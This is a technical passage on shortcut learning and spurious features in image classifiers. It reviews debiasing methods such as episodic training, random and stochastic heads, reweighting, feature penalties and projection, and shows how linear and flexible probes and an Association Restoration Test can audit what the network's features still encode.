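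Periodically resetting part or all of a network can improve its general accuracy. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) found that even 25 resets gave a consistent advantage in plain training, but only a limited one when training already used modern data augmentation and optimization. These results are about general accuracy, so they don't show how resets affect the network's reliance on shortcuts.

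Another option is to train the head only briefly before training it together with the pretrained extractor. An untrained head passes large gradients in arbitrary directions to the extractor, which may distort good features. A head that already fits every training example passes back almost no gradient, because Wᵀ(p − y) approaches zero as p approaches y. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) reports better validation accuracy when the head's own training stopped before convergence. An undertrained head therefore lets the extractor change, but it doesn't ensure that the change favours the core feature.

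### Episodic training with classifiers from other domains

A head can also be weak because it has never seen a particular kind of image. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Training for Domain Generalization*, use such heads to train models for new domains. A domain is a part of the data with its own style or conditions, such as photographs, cartoons or sketches. Domain generalization means training on several domains and testing on another without using any of its examples. The method combines four kinds of update:

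1. For each domain i, train a separate extractor φ_i and head W_i on that domain alone.
2. Train a shared extractor φ and head W on all the domains with ordinary cross-entropy.
3. Pass images from domain i through the shared extractor and the head of a different domain j. Update only φ to reduce ℓ(W_j·φ(x_i), y_i).
4. Pass images from domain i through the extractor of domain j and the shared head. Update only W to reduce ℓ(W·φ_j(x_i), y_i).

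In the third update, the error signal passes back through W_j to the extractor but doesn't change W_j. Otherwise W_j would have been trained on domain i. The fourth update leaves φ_j unchanged for the same reason. After training, a user keeps only φ and W.

The third update can weaken a shortcut if the domains disagree about it. Suppose 95% of birds match their background in one domain, and 95% have the opposite background in another. After one gradient step, the two domains' heads have the weights (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.9) on bird and background. Suppose also that the shared extractor only controls how strongly it passes on each feature. While the scores are near zero, sending one domain's images through the other's head changes these strengths in proportion to

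(0.5 × 0.5, −0.9 × 0.9) = (0.25, −0.81)

The extractor strengthens the bird and weakens the background.

Li and colleagues tested the method on PACS, which has images of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each row of the table shows results on one domain held out for testing. "Joint" means ordinary training on the other three domains. AlexNet is an older convolutional network. The episodic results include an additional random classifier, described below.

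| Test domain | AlexNet, joint | AlexNet, episodic | ResNet-18, joint | ResNet-18, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 63.4% | 64.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% |
| Cartoons | 66.1% | 72.3% | 73.9% | 77.0% |
| Photographs | 88.5% | 86.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| Sketches | 56.6% | 65.0% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| Average | 68.7% | 72.0% | 79.1% | 81.5% |

Episodic training helps on every test domain except photographs. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so photographs are probably the test domain most similar to what they had already been trained on.

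### Adding a frozen random classifier

The third update requires all domains to have the same classes. For domains with different classes, Li and colleagues replace W_j with a head W_r that has random weights and has never seen any data. The extractor also minimizes

ℓ(W_r·φ(x), y)

and again the gradient passes through the head without updating it. Each domain can have its own random head with the right number of classes.

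Their algorithm draws W_r only once, before training. W_r resembles the fixed heads of the previous section, except that the extractor also has to work with an ordinary learned head, which makes the final predictions.

In the PACS ablation with AlexNet, the third update raised average accuracy by 1.6 points over joint training, and the fourth added another 0.5. The full method gained 3.3 points, so the random classifier added the remaining 1.2 on top of the other two updates. Its effect might differ without them.

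Li and colleagues tested the random classifier by itself on a larger problem. They trained a ResNet-18 on five datasets, including traffic signs and house numbers, and joined its features to those of the original ImageNet network. They then fitted linear classifiers to these frozen features for four new datasets.

| New dataset | Joint training | With random classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 17.4% | 17.7% |
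| Textures | 37.7% | 40.2% |
| Flowers | 56.3% | 55.4% |
| Human actions | 43.3% | 45.7% |
| Average | 38.7% | 39.7% |

The gain is one point on average and comes from two of the datasets. The random classifier's loss also had little weight in this experiment. Li and colleagues set the weight to 2.5/(t + 50) at iteration t, so it started at 0.05 and fell to 0.0025 by iteration 950. The weights add up to about 19 over all 100,000 iterations. If the random classifier caused the improvement, it did so mostly at the very start of training.

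### Drawing the head from a learned distribution

A stochastic classifier changes at every step but keeps a learned average, which avoids the problem with heads that average to zero. Zhou, Loy and Liu (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization with Stochastic StyleMatch*, use one to train on several domains when only a few images have labels. At each step they draw the head's vector for class c as

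w_c = μ_c + softplus(σ_c) ⊙ ε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

where μ_c is the learned average and σ_c sets the learned spread in each direction. The function softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s) keeps the spread positive, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The class probabilities come from the cosine similarity between the features h and each class vector:

p(y | x) = exp(cos(h, w_y)/τ) / Σ_c exp(cos(h, w_c)/τ), with τ = 0.05

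The labelled images contribute the usual loss, −log p(y | x). Writing the draw as a function of ε lets the gradient pass through the random step, so it updates the extractor, the averages and the spreads together. Episodic training instead holds the borrowed or random head constant while it updates the extractor. The spreads shrink during training, so the heads become increasingly alike, and at test time the model uses μ_c.

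Zhou and colleagues added this head to FixMatch, which treats the model's own confident predictions on unlabelled images as labels. The head raised average accuracy by about 2 points on PACS and 1 point on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four domains. With an ordinary head, the share of predictions that passed the 95% confidence threshold rose above their accuracy, so the network trained on many wrong labels. With the stochastic head, the share and the accuracy stayed much closer. The random part therefore helped as intended, by reducing overconfidence when labels were scarce.

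It could even increase the use of a spurious feature. In the two-feature example, suppose the extractor outputs (p·y, q·a), and the head's weights on these two features have mean 1 and variance σ². The average squared loss is then

E[(y − p·y − q·a)²] + σ²(p² + q²)

Because of the second term, the loss is lower when the prediction is divided between both features than when it all rests on one. Any one feature may get a poor weight in the next draw, so a second feature that usually agrees with it is a useful backup. The best ratio of background to bird, q/p, is 0.9σ²/(0.19 + σ²), the same as for whitened features with proportional noise. It is zero with a constant head and 0.31 at σ² = 0.1. Zhou and colleagues use cosine similarity and let the spread shrink, so 0.31 doesn't carry over to their network.

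### Shortcuts that every domain shares

The main objection to all these methods is that a spurious feature present in every training domain is as useful to a random or unfamiliar head as a core feature. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) makes a related point about choosing which images to label: core and spurious features are equally useful for modelling the input, so they can't be distinguished from the input alone. The paper instead defines core features by their stability, meaning that once they are known, the environment gives no further information about the label. This definition can identify the bird only if the relationship between background and label varies across environments.

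In the episodic example, suppose 95% of birds match their background in both domains. Each domain's head now has the weights (0.5, 0.9), so sending images through the other head changes the strengths in proportion to (0.25, 0.81). The background grows more than three times as fast as the bird because the other head has learned the same shortcut. If the correlation is weakened to 80% in one domain, that domain's head has the weights (0.5, 0.6) and the update is proportional to (0.25, 0.54), so the background still grows more than twice as fast as the bird.

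A random head can't use disagreement between domains in this way. With weights of (1, 1), it passes on (0.5, 0.9) from a domain where the background matches and (0.5, −0.9) from one where it is reversed. The average is (0.5, 0), the same as any head with equal weights would get from group-balanced data. The data, rather than the random weights, remove the shortcut here.

The PACS experiments don't test this objection. They measure whether a model recognizes a familiar object in a new style, and neither Li and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues added a shortcut to every training domain. *Spawrious* (2023), the benchmark of generated dog pictures, is a better test because it can pair each class with a background in training and reverse the pairing at test time. Training otherwise identical networks with and without the random head, then comparing them on the reversed images, would isolate the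 head's effect.

### Weak classifiers that find exceptions

Other methods train a weak classifier to rely on the shortcut and use its mistakes to find examples that break the correlation. They use the weak classifier only to weight examples, not as a head for the extractor. AFR's error-based weights have a similar role in training the head.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two complete networks side by side. The biased network uses the generalized cross-entropy loss,

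(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability of the correct class and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Its gradient is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy, so examples that the network already finds easy count for more. The other network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

r(x) = ℓ_B/(ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network. The two networks have separate extractors.

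Suppose the biased network predicts from the background with 95% confidence, while the other network still gives both classes a probability of ½. Majority examples then get a weight of 0.07 and minority examples 0.81. This raises the minority's share of the total weight from 5% to 38%, which is just enough for the model in the two-feature example to classify minority examples correctly after its first gradient step.

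Too much bias in the first network would give the minority too much weight, though. With q = 0.5, the biased network's highest confidence from the background alone is 99.7% instead of 95%. The minority would then start with 92% of the weight, and the second network would first learn the reverse shortcut.

Nam and colleagues tested this on shortcuts present throughout the training set. In their test sets, each class appears equally often with every color or corruption. Group DRO had labels for the spurious feature.

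| Dataset | Exceptions in training | ERM | Group DRO | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 77.6% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.3% | 59.7% | 63.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 60.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 17.9% | 29.3% | 31.7% |

Because results for the exceptions are reported separately, the accuracy on images that follow the correlation can be calculated. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, ERM correctly classified about 100% of digits in their usual color and 28% of digits in other colors. Learning from Failure scored about 62% and 63%, so it relied very little on color but was still poor at recognizing digits, compared with 96.4% for an ordinary network trained on data where color and digit were unrelated. With 5% exceptions, Learning from Failure did slightly worse on digits in their usual color (82%) than on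 the others (86%), which may be a mild case of the reverse shortcut.

The method depends on the spurious feature being easier to learn than the core one. Nam and colleagues checked this on Colored MNIST by swapping which feature was core and which was spurious, with 1% of examples breaking the correlation between color and digit. Spurious colors reduced accuracy at recognizing digits from 96.4% to 50.3%, but spurious digits had almost no effect on accuracy at recognizing colors.

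It also depends on the quality of one biased network. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, found that the share of real exceptions among such a network's mistakes varied widely with its learning rate, and by up to 4 points with its initial weights. They therefore use a committee of 30 or 40 small classifiers, each trained on its own random subset of the data. If c is the share of the committee that classifies an example correctly, the main classifier gives that example the weight

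1/(c + 0.02)

An example's weight is 50 when every committee member classifies it wrongly and about 1 when every member is right. On CelebA, each member's subset has 300 images, which would include only two or three blond men on average, so most members learn to associate blond hair with women. Each member also learns from the main classifier's predictions on images outside its subset. As the main classifier improves, the weights shift towards the examples that are still difficult for it.

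Kim and colleagues trained an extractor without labels, then froze it and used it for both the committee and the main classifier. An ordinary classifier on this extractor had a worst-group accuracy of 38.5% on CelebA, so learning features without labels did not prevent the shortcut. Using the committee's weights raised worst-group accuracy to 85.5%. On ImageNet-9, which has nine broad object classes, the weights made no clear difference.

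*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses a weak classifier for a similar purpose. It trains a network for one epoch, uses that network's predictions on CelebA as labels for the spurious feature, and then searches an ordinary model for a less biased subnetwork. Its results are competitive with those of Learning from Failure and the biased committee.

### What reweighting can change in the extractor

Unlike a random head, reweighting can counter a shortcut that every domain shares, if the training set contains some exceptions. It does this by changing the gradient that reaches the extractor. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect a larger effective minority share to slow the initial learning of the spurious feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) tries to give the core feature a head start by training on a small group-balanced set first and gradually adding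 the rest of the training data. This method requires group labels.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) shows how closely weights can approximate balanced data. On Waterbirds, using features from an ERM network, it gave landbirds on land an average weight of 0.37 and waterbirds on land 12.43. Multiplying the average weights by the group sizes gives the following shares:

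| Group | Share of images | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 27% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 30% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 15% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 29% |

Worst-group accuracy was 91.0% with these weights. A version without group labels reached 89.3%, but it used the whole validation set as its reference, where the backgrounds are already balanced.

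When exceptions are very rare, reweighting has few examples to upweight. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) describes this as a continuing weakness of existing methods, and the Colored MNIST results at 0.5% fit this. If the training data contains no exceptions, there is nothing to upweight.

Higher accuracy after reweighting also doesn't prove that the extractor has improved. Izmailov and colleagues found that most of group DRO's advantage over ERM disappeared after they fitted new heads to both extractors on balanced data. Running the same comparison on extractors trained with Learning from Failure or with random heads would show whether these methods improve the extractor's representation of the core feature or mainly change how the head uses it.

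## What a probe can still read after debiasing

In Lu and Ji's audit, linear probes recovered the dog's setting about as well from debiased models as from an ERM model. How much such a result means depends on how the auditors fit the probes and what they compare the scores with.

### How to run the audit

For Waterbirds, the audit takes five steps:

1. Freeze the extractor and compute the features of images that played no part in training it.
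2. Separate the waterbirds from the landbirds. Within each class, keep equal numbers of images on water and on land, and split them at random into a fitting set and a test set.
3. Fit a linear probe to each class's fitting set to predict the background.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test set of the same class.
5. Repeat the steps with the same images for an ERM model and for an untrained network, and once more with the background labels shuffled.

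The probe needs a test set separate from its training set because, with 2,048 features, it can overfit a few hundred images as easily as DFR's head can. Neither set should include images used to train the extractor, because of the same memorization that weakens DFR when its head is retrained on those images.

Step 2 keeps information about the bird from being mistaken for information about the background. A probe that recognized only the bird would predict the background correctly for 95% of the Waterbirds training images. Comparing average features has the same problem. Suppose an extractor gives all waterbirds one feature vector and all landbirds another, regardless of background. Waterbirds make up 85% of the training images with water and 2% of those with land, so the average features for the two backgrounds still differ by 84% of the distance between the two vectors. Comparing the averages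 within each class gives a difference of zero.

Training the probe on shuffled labels shows what it scores by chance. With balanced groups this is 50% on average, but on 100 test images a useless probe can easily score between 40% and 60%. Probing the ERM model shows whether debiasing changed anything. A probe accuracy of 80% after debiasing is a clear reduction if the ERM model's is 95%, but not if it is also 80%. Probing an untrained network shows how well the probe can score without learned features. Random convolutional filters preserve much of an image's color and texture, which may be enough to tell water from forest.

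*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) shows why such reference points matter. The study tried to make a trained network forget one class of images, then compared the result with an untrained network and with a network retrained without that class. On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was about 52 points more recoverable from the unlearned network than from the retrained one, so the method had clearly failed to remove it. On CIFAR-100 the gap was small, but mainly because the class was still recoverable from the retrained network, which had never seen it. For a spurious feature, the matching reference would be a network trained on data in which background and bird are unrelated.

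DFR can't change the result of this audit, because the probe receives the same features before and after. The scores for DFR and ERM can still differ if each uses a separately trained extractor. This was the case in *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026), where gender probes scored 93.2% for ERM and 91.9% for DFR. Deng, Lin and Yang withdrew an earlier claim that the two scores had to be equal, because their DFR run had started from its own extractor. The difference therefore gives no information about the effect of retraining the head.

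### A penalty on the extractor

Deng and colleagues try to reduce recoverability by changing how the extractor trains. Their method, BiasFlow Regularization (BFR), adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_CE + λ·(1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)‖²/d

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, C is the number of classes, d is the number of features, and μ(c, a) is the average feature vector of the images in class c whose spurious feature has the value a. On CelebA, the penalty pulls the average feature vector of blond men towards that of blond women, and does the same for men and women who aren't blond. Like group DRO, the method needs a group label for every training image.

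Blond men are so rare that a random batch of 128 images contains about one on average, and only about 30% of batches contain two or more. When a batch has fewer than two, BFR uses a running average from earlier batches. The penalty can then move the blond women towards the stored average, but it can't move the blond men.

With the original heads, BFR raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 43.9% to 54.6% on CelebA and from 56.7% to 82.7% on UrbanCars. Group DRO gained less on CelebA, from 86.3% to 88.0%, and Just Train Twice gained almost nothing on Waterbirds.

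In the more informative experiment, Deng and colleagues set aside the original heads, froze the CelebA extractors (each a ResNet-18), and fitted three new linear classifiers to each one. The first predicts hair color and is trained on the ordinary training set, which has few blond men. The second also predicts hair color but is trained on group-balanced validation data. The third is a probe for gender. Each cell of the table gives the result without and with BFR, averaged over three runs. The DebiAN method trains a second network to discover unknown biases.

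| Extractor trained with | Worst group, head fitted to biased data | Worst group, head fitted to balanced data | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.0% → 44.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% | 93.2% → 80.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.8% → 60.0% | 80.2% → 82.6% | 90.6% → 61.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 36.5% → 42.2% | 81.3% → 79.6% | 93.4% → 86.6% |
| DFR | 42.2% → 44.4% | 80.2% → 79.8% | 91.9% → 67.5% |
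| DebiAN | 45.4% → 52.6% | 80.0% → 79.6% | 92.8% → 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 40.7% → 64.1% | 81.3% → 84.4% | 92.5% → 72.2% |

Without BFR, group DRO's extractor is hardly more robust than ERM's. Its worst-group accuracy is 86.3% with its own head and 40.7% with a new head fitted to biased data. Some of that drop may come from fitting the new head to images the extractor was trained on, rather than from gender. BFR raises the accuracy with the new head to 64.1%, the largest gain in the table. When the new head is fitted to balanced data, all the extractors score about the same with and without BFR, so the penalty did little harm to the features for hair color.

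BFR lowers the accuracy of every gender probe, but most of them can still predict gender. A probe that always predicted "woman" would be right on about 61% of the CelebA test images. Knowing hair color wouldn't raise that score, because women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people. With BFR, the probe for group DRO scores 72.2%, which is 11 points above this baseline, compared with 31 points above it without BFR.

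Learning from Failure with BFR appears to reach the baseline, but its three runs had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. At least one run must have scored below 58%, which is worse than always answering "woman". This suggests the probe was badly fitted, and a better one might still predict gender from the features. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a within-class probe on balanced groups would make these results easier to interpret.

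Extractors from which gender was harder to predict did not always do better when a new head was fitted to biased data. With BFR, gender is harder to predict from DFR's extractor than from group DRO's (67.5% against 72.2%), yet a new head fitted to biased data does 20 points worse on DFR's. This is possible because a head can misclassify blond men without identifying gender accurately in everyone.

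### Why equal averages leave gender recoverable

BFR nearly equalized the average features it targets. For the ERM extractor, the squared distance between them fell from 0.090 to 0.001 per feature. Over the 512 features of a ResNet-18, the total distance fell from about 6.8 to 0.7. Whether a probe can still detect the remaining distance depends on how much the features vary. If their standard deviation in the direction of the remaining difference is 0.4, a probe can still classify about 81% of a balanced test set correctly.

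The penalty also depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature divides the penalty by four, and doubling the head's weights then restores the original predictions. A network can therefore lower the penalty without making any information harder for a probe to recover.

A feature can still reveal the background even if its average is exactly the same on both backgrounds. Suppose a feature is 0 for every waterbird on land, and either +1 or −1, equally often, for waterbirds on water. Its average is 0 on both backgrounds, so a logistic regression trained to predict the background of these images gives it no weight. But a classifier that checks whether the feature is 0 identifies the background every time.

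### Losses on other attributes

A penalty aimed at gender can also remove information that another task needs. Deng and colleagues fitted probes on the frozen extractors to predict 11 other CelebA attributes. For five of these attributes, the table shows the largest loss and the size of the attribute's correlation with gender.

| Attribute | Correlation with gender | Largest loss of probe accuracy | Extractor |
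|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 0.10 | 13.2 points | DebiAN |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 9.9 points | DFR |
| Rated attractive | 0.30 | 13.2 points | DFR |
| Heavy makeup | 0.68 | 20.8 points | DFR |
| Lipstick | 0.79 | 29.6 points | Learning from Failure |

Losses on lipstick and makeup are hard to avoid, because these attributes are good evidence of gender in this dataset. The loss of 13.2 points on open mouths is more worrying, since an open mouth has little to do with gender. For group DRO, the loss on open mouths was only 0.3 points.

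Small drops in probe scores on rare attributes may understate how much information was lost. With BFR, the probe for pale skin scored 95.8% on all six extractors, compared with 95.9% to 96.0% without it. The scores vary so little between extractors that the probe probably predicts "not pale" nearly every time, so they are weak evidence of whether pale skin is still recoverable.

New heads trained on the frozen extractors for a different task, recognizing smiles, gave mixed results when they used the ordinary training data. BFR raised worst-group accuracy for group DRO from 74.0% to 79.6%, but lowered it for Just Train Twice from 71.3% to 68.0%.

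Deng and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after adding a watermark to half of the training images. BFR raised accuracy on watermarked test images from 52.6% to 75.6% and left accuracy on ordinary images at 76.0%. If they added the watermark regardless of class, as their description suggests, it didn't predict the label, so it wasn't a spurious feature in the sense used here. The result would then show only that BFR can make a network less sensitive to an unwanted detail.

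### Deleting individual features

A simpler approach is to find the individual features that encode an unwanted attribute and overwrite them. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), on CLIP features of face photographs. SFID uses a random forest to rank the 512 features by how well they predict the attribute, then replaces each of the top 100 with its average over images for which the forest was unsure.

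After debiasing, a linear probe's accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.7% to 94.0% for gender, from 71.4% to 70.9% for race and from 60.2% to 59.6% for age. Chance would be 50% for gender, about 14% for the seven race categories and 11% for the nine age groups.

A rough calculation shows why deleting a fifth of the features has so little effect. Suppose all 512 features carried equal and independent evidence of gender. The remaining 412 would keep √(412/512) ≈ 90% of the original signal-to-noise ratio, and accuracy would fall from 94.7% to about 92.6%. The actual drop was even smaller, even though SFID deleted the features that its forest ranked as most useful. The remaining features must therefore largely duplicate the deleted ones.

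Zhao and colleagues instead remove directions in feature space, each of which can combine all 512 features. They use iterative null-space projection (INLP), which fits a linear probe, projects the features onto the space at right angles to the probe's weights, and repeats. They also add back a constant average. The table shows what linear probes could still predict.

| Removed | Gender | Race | Age |
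|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 100 features chosen for gender | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| 10 directions for gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 10 directions for race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 10 directions for age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Removing ten directions for gender left the information about race and age intact. But removing ten for race also removed much of the information about gender, and removing ten for age removed nearly all of it. Removing a single direction wasn't enough even for gender, which a probe could still predict with 92.9% accuracy.

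The evidence that individual features mix several attributes is weaker than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They report severe overlap between the top 100 features for different attributes, with 37 shared by gender and race, 31 by age and gender, and 20 by age and race. Two random sets of 100 features out of 512 would share 19.5 on average, so the overlap between age and race is no more than expected by chance.

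### Core and spurious features in pretrained networks

The small networks studied by Qiu and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar kept core and spurious features in largely separate neurons, but pretrained image networks separate them less cleanly. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues used outlines of the birds in Waterbirds to measure how much each feature responds to the bird rather than the background, then fitted a head to only the features that responded most to the bird.

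Keeping the best 100 of the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Selecting features no longer helped after a random rotation of the feature space. Some individual features therefore specialize in the background, but not enough to solve the problem. Darbinyan and colleagues found no distinct background features in DINOv2, and selection made the results worse.

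Mixed features can still be separable. If one feature equals bird + background and another equals bird − background, deleting either leaves a mixture, but their sum contains only the bird. Darbinyan and colleagues look for such combinations with a linear autoencoder, which transforms the features with one linear map and reconstructs them with another. The transformed features have three parts. The first has to predict the bird, the second has to predict the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed for reconstruction. An extra penalty makes the first two parts statistically independent. Training uses group labels to sample all four groups equally.

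A head fitted only to the bird part reached 78.7%. Keeping only the 20 directions in which that part varies most raised this to 81.7%, nearly as high as the 82.9% from heads trained on test images with balanced backgrounds. However, these heads had no weight penalty, and DFR reached 88.7% with an ImageNet extractor, so separating out the bird part is more useful for studying the features than for replacing DFR.

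### Hiding an attribute from an adversary

In adversarial training, a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the unwanted attribute from the extractor's features. The extractor learns features that predict the label but make the adversary fail. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to predict the age of mice from gene activity without relying on attributes such as the dataset a sample came from.

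When Paul and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression to the finished features as a probe, it still recovered considerable information about the attributes. The method had seemed to work during training, when the adversary's loss rose and then levelled off and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes. A stronger adversary usually lowered the probe's balanced accuracy, though not steadily. Elazar and Goldberg had reported the same kind of failure earlier.

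One reason a probe can still read the attribute after debiasing is that the adversary has limited capacity and must track features that change during training, while a later probe can be trained for as long as needed on fixed features. Another is that the attribute may be related to the label. If the label is age and one dataset contains mostly old mice, any features that reveal age also give some information about which dataset a mouse came from. Removing all of that information would make age harder to predict. Testing the probe on mice of similar age would show how much information about the dataset remains beyond age.

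### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe that performs at chance doesn't prove the information about an attribute is gone. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, found a case in which removing the linear signal made the attribute easier for a flexible probe to recover. They studied single evaluation scores, not an extractor's features, so the case illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is in image networks.

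One of Weon and Kang's scores came from a classifier of sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset similar to MultiNLI. They predicted this score from surface features such as word frequencies and subtracted the prediction, a step called residualization. They then tested whether probes could use the remaining score to recover a yes-or-no guess at the label that was based only on the surface features. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

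| Probe | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.627 | 0.451 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.827 |
| Small neural network | 0.627 | 0.881 |

The likely cause is that more than 93% of the original scores were close to 0 or 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score predicted from the surface features is always either 0.7 ("yes") or 0.3 ("no"). Subtracting it from an original score of exactly 0 or 1 gives −0.7 or +0.3 for "yes", and −0.3 or +0.7 for "no". Sorted from lowest to highest, the results alternate between "yes" and "no". A linear probe can't separate the two groups because it can set only one threshold, but a random forest can divide the range into several intervals.

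The real scores follow nearly this pattern. The share of "yes" guesses was 93% in the lowest band of remaining scores, about 26% in the next two, 88% in the fourth and 35% in the highest. The problem didn't appear in the question-answering datasets, where the original scores weren't concentrated near two values. On one of them, WikiQA, subtraction lowered the forest's AUROC from 0.672 to 0.513.

Weon and Kang removed the signal with a nonlinear method. They sorted the examples into about 20 groups by what the surface features predicted, then replaced each score with its rank within its group. The ranks are spread evenly in every group, so they reveal almost nothing about which group an example came from. On SNLI, the forest's AUROC fell to 0.506, compared with 0.502 for shuffled scores. The drawback is that a rank no longer means what the original score did.

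An audit should therefore include at least one flexible probe. It needs the same controls as the linear probe, and the shuffled-label control matters more because a flexible probe overfits more easily.

### When a readable feature is not used

The opposite mistake is to treat a high probe score as evidence that the model relies on the feature. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to recognize squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, each shape appeared in its usual part of the picture. The extractor encoded position: images with similar positions had somewhat similar features, which was not the case when position and shape were unrelated. This did no measurable harm, since the network did slightly better on test images without the correlation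 than a network trained on images without it.

A probe may not measure the feature it is meant to predict. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for the spurious feature can use the core feature even when the spurious feature alone would give it 100% accuracy. The proof covers maximum-margin probes and assumes that the core feature separates the examples closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the spurious feature.

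Suppose the bird feature is always ±1, and the background feature is ±1 when the background matches the bird and ±2 when it doesn't. A background probe that puts no weight on the bird feature can classify every image correctly with a margin of 1. Weights of 1/3 on the bird and 2/3 on the background also classify every image correctly, but with a margin of 1.34, so a maximum-margin probe gives the bird half as much weight as the background. Fitting the probe within each class prevents this, because the bird feature is then constant. It doesn't help with other correlated features. For example, a gender probe on CelebA may still be detecting lipstick.

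The mixed weights are a problem for INLP because it removes whatever direction the probe uses. In the example, removing the probe's direction changes the bird feature from c to 0.8c − 0.4s, where c is the original bird feature and s is the background feature. A head that used only the bird feature now also depends on the background, a shortcut it did not have before. Kumar and colleagues show that repeated projections can eventually destroy all the features. In their experiments, the stronger the correlation between the attribute and the label, the more of the core features INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing at random. This may also explain why removing race from the CLIP features also removed so much information about gender.

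Some audits test for reliance by removing an attribute from the features and checking whether accuracy falls. Kumar and colleagues show that this can give the wrong answer, because accuracy may also fall when the removal damages the core feature. One measure in *BiasFlow* has a similar weakness. It removes the direction between the average features of men and women, then compares the change in accuracy between groups. On CelebA, the changes differed by 55.5 points for Just Train Twice. But that direction also reflects the different shares of blond people among men and women, so removing it can affect information about hair color as well as gender. Deng and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as proof that the model used gender. Changing the spurious feature in the image itself, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with backgrounds, avoids having to find the right direction in feature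 space.

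## Testing whether a readable shortcut can be put back to use

A head may give the background too little weight to flip many predictions, so accuracy stays high. A probe can't detect that weight because it doesn't use the head. An audit therefore needs a third test that changes the features, keeps the original head, and checks whether the predictions start to follow the spurious feature. The amplification that Lu and Ji applied to the SpuCoDogs models is such a test. They call it the Association Restoration Test (ART).

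### How the Association Restoration Test works

ART needs held-out images with labels for both the class and the spurious feature. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the network and compute the features of held-out training images. Split these images into a direction set and a gate set with the same group proportions.
2. For each class c, subtract the class mean μ_c from the features. Remove a fraction ρ = 0.5 of whatever lies along the line between the class means, so that the result reflects the label less. Then subtract the average for one value of the spurious feature from the average for the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This is the restoring direction, u_c.
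3. On the gate set, measure how far apart the two groups lie along u_c, in standard deviations. Keep the direction only if the gap exceeds τ = 0.5 and each group has at least 20 images. Otherwise, leave that class unchanged.
4. For each test image of class c, replace its features h with h + β·u_c(u_c·(h − μ_c)), where β = 2.
5. Apply the original head to the new features and compare its accuracy with the accuracy at β = 0.

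Only this final comparison uses the test set, so the directions can't be fitted to its quirks. The threshold in step 3 is lenient, since a single cutoff between two groups half a standard deviation apart would classify only about 60% of a balanced set correctly. The minimum of 20 images is harder to meet on Waterbirds, where the whole training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

In the two-feature example, suppose a debiased head has weights of 1 on the bird and 0.2 on the background. A waterbird on land has the features (1, −2) and a score of 0.6, so the head classifies it correctly. If 95% of the waterbirds in the direction set are on water, their mean is (1, 1.8). Without the correction for the label (ρ = 0), the restoring direction is (0, 1), and this bird lies 3.8 below the mean along it. ART then changes its score to 0.6 − 0.76β:

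| β | Features | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −2) | 0.60 | Waterbird |
| 0.25 | (1, −2.95) | 0.41 | Waterbird |
| 0.79 | (1, −5.0) | 0.00 | Tie |
| 2 | (1, −9.6) | −0.92 | Landbird |

A waterbird on water is only 0.2 from the mean, so β = 2 moves its background feature from 2 to 2.4. ART mostly moves the rare examples, and it moves them further when the direction set is less balanced. With balanced groups, the prediction in the example would flip at β = 1.5.

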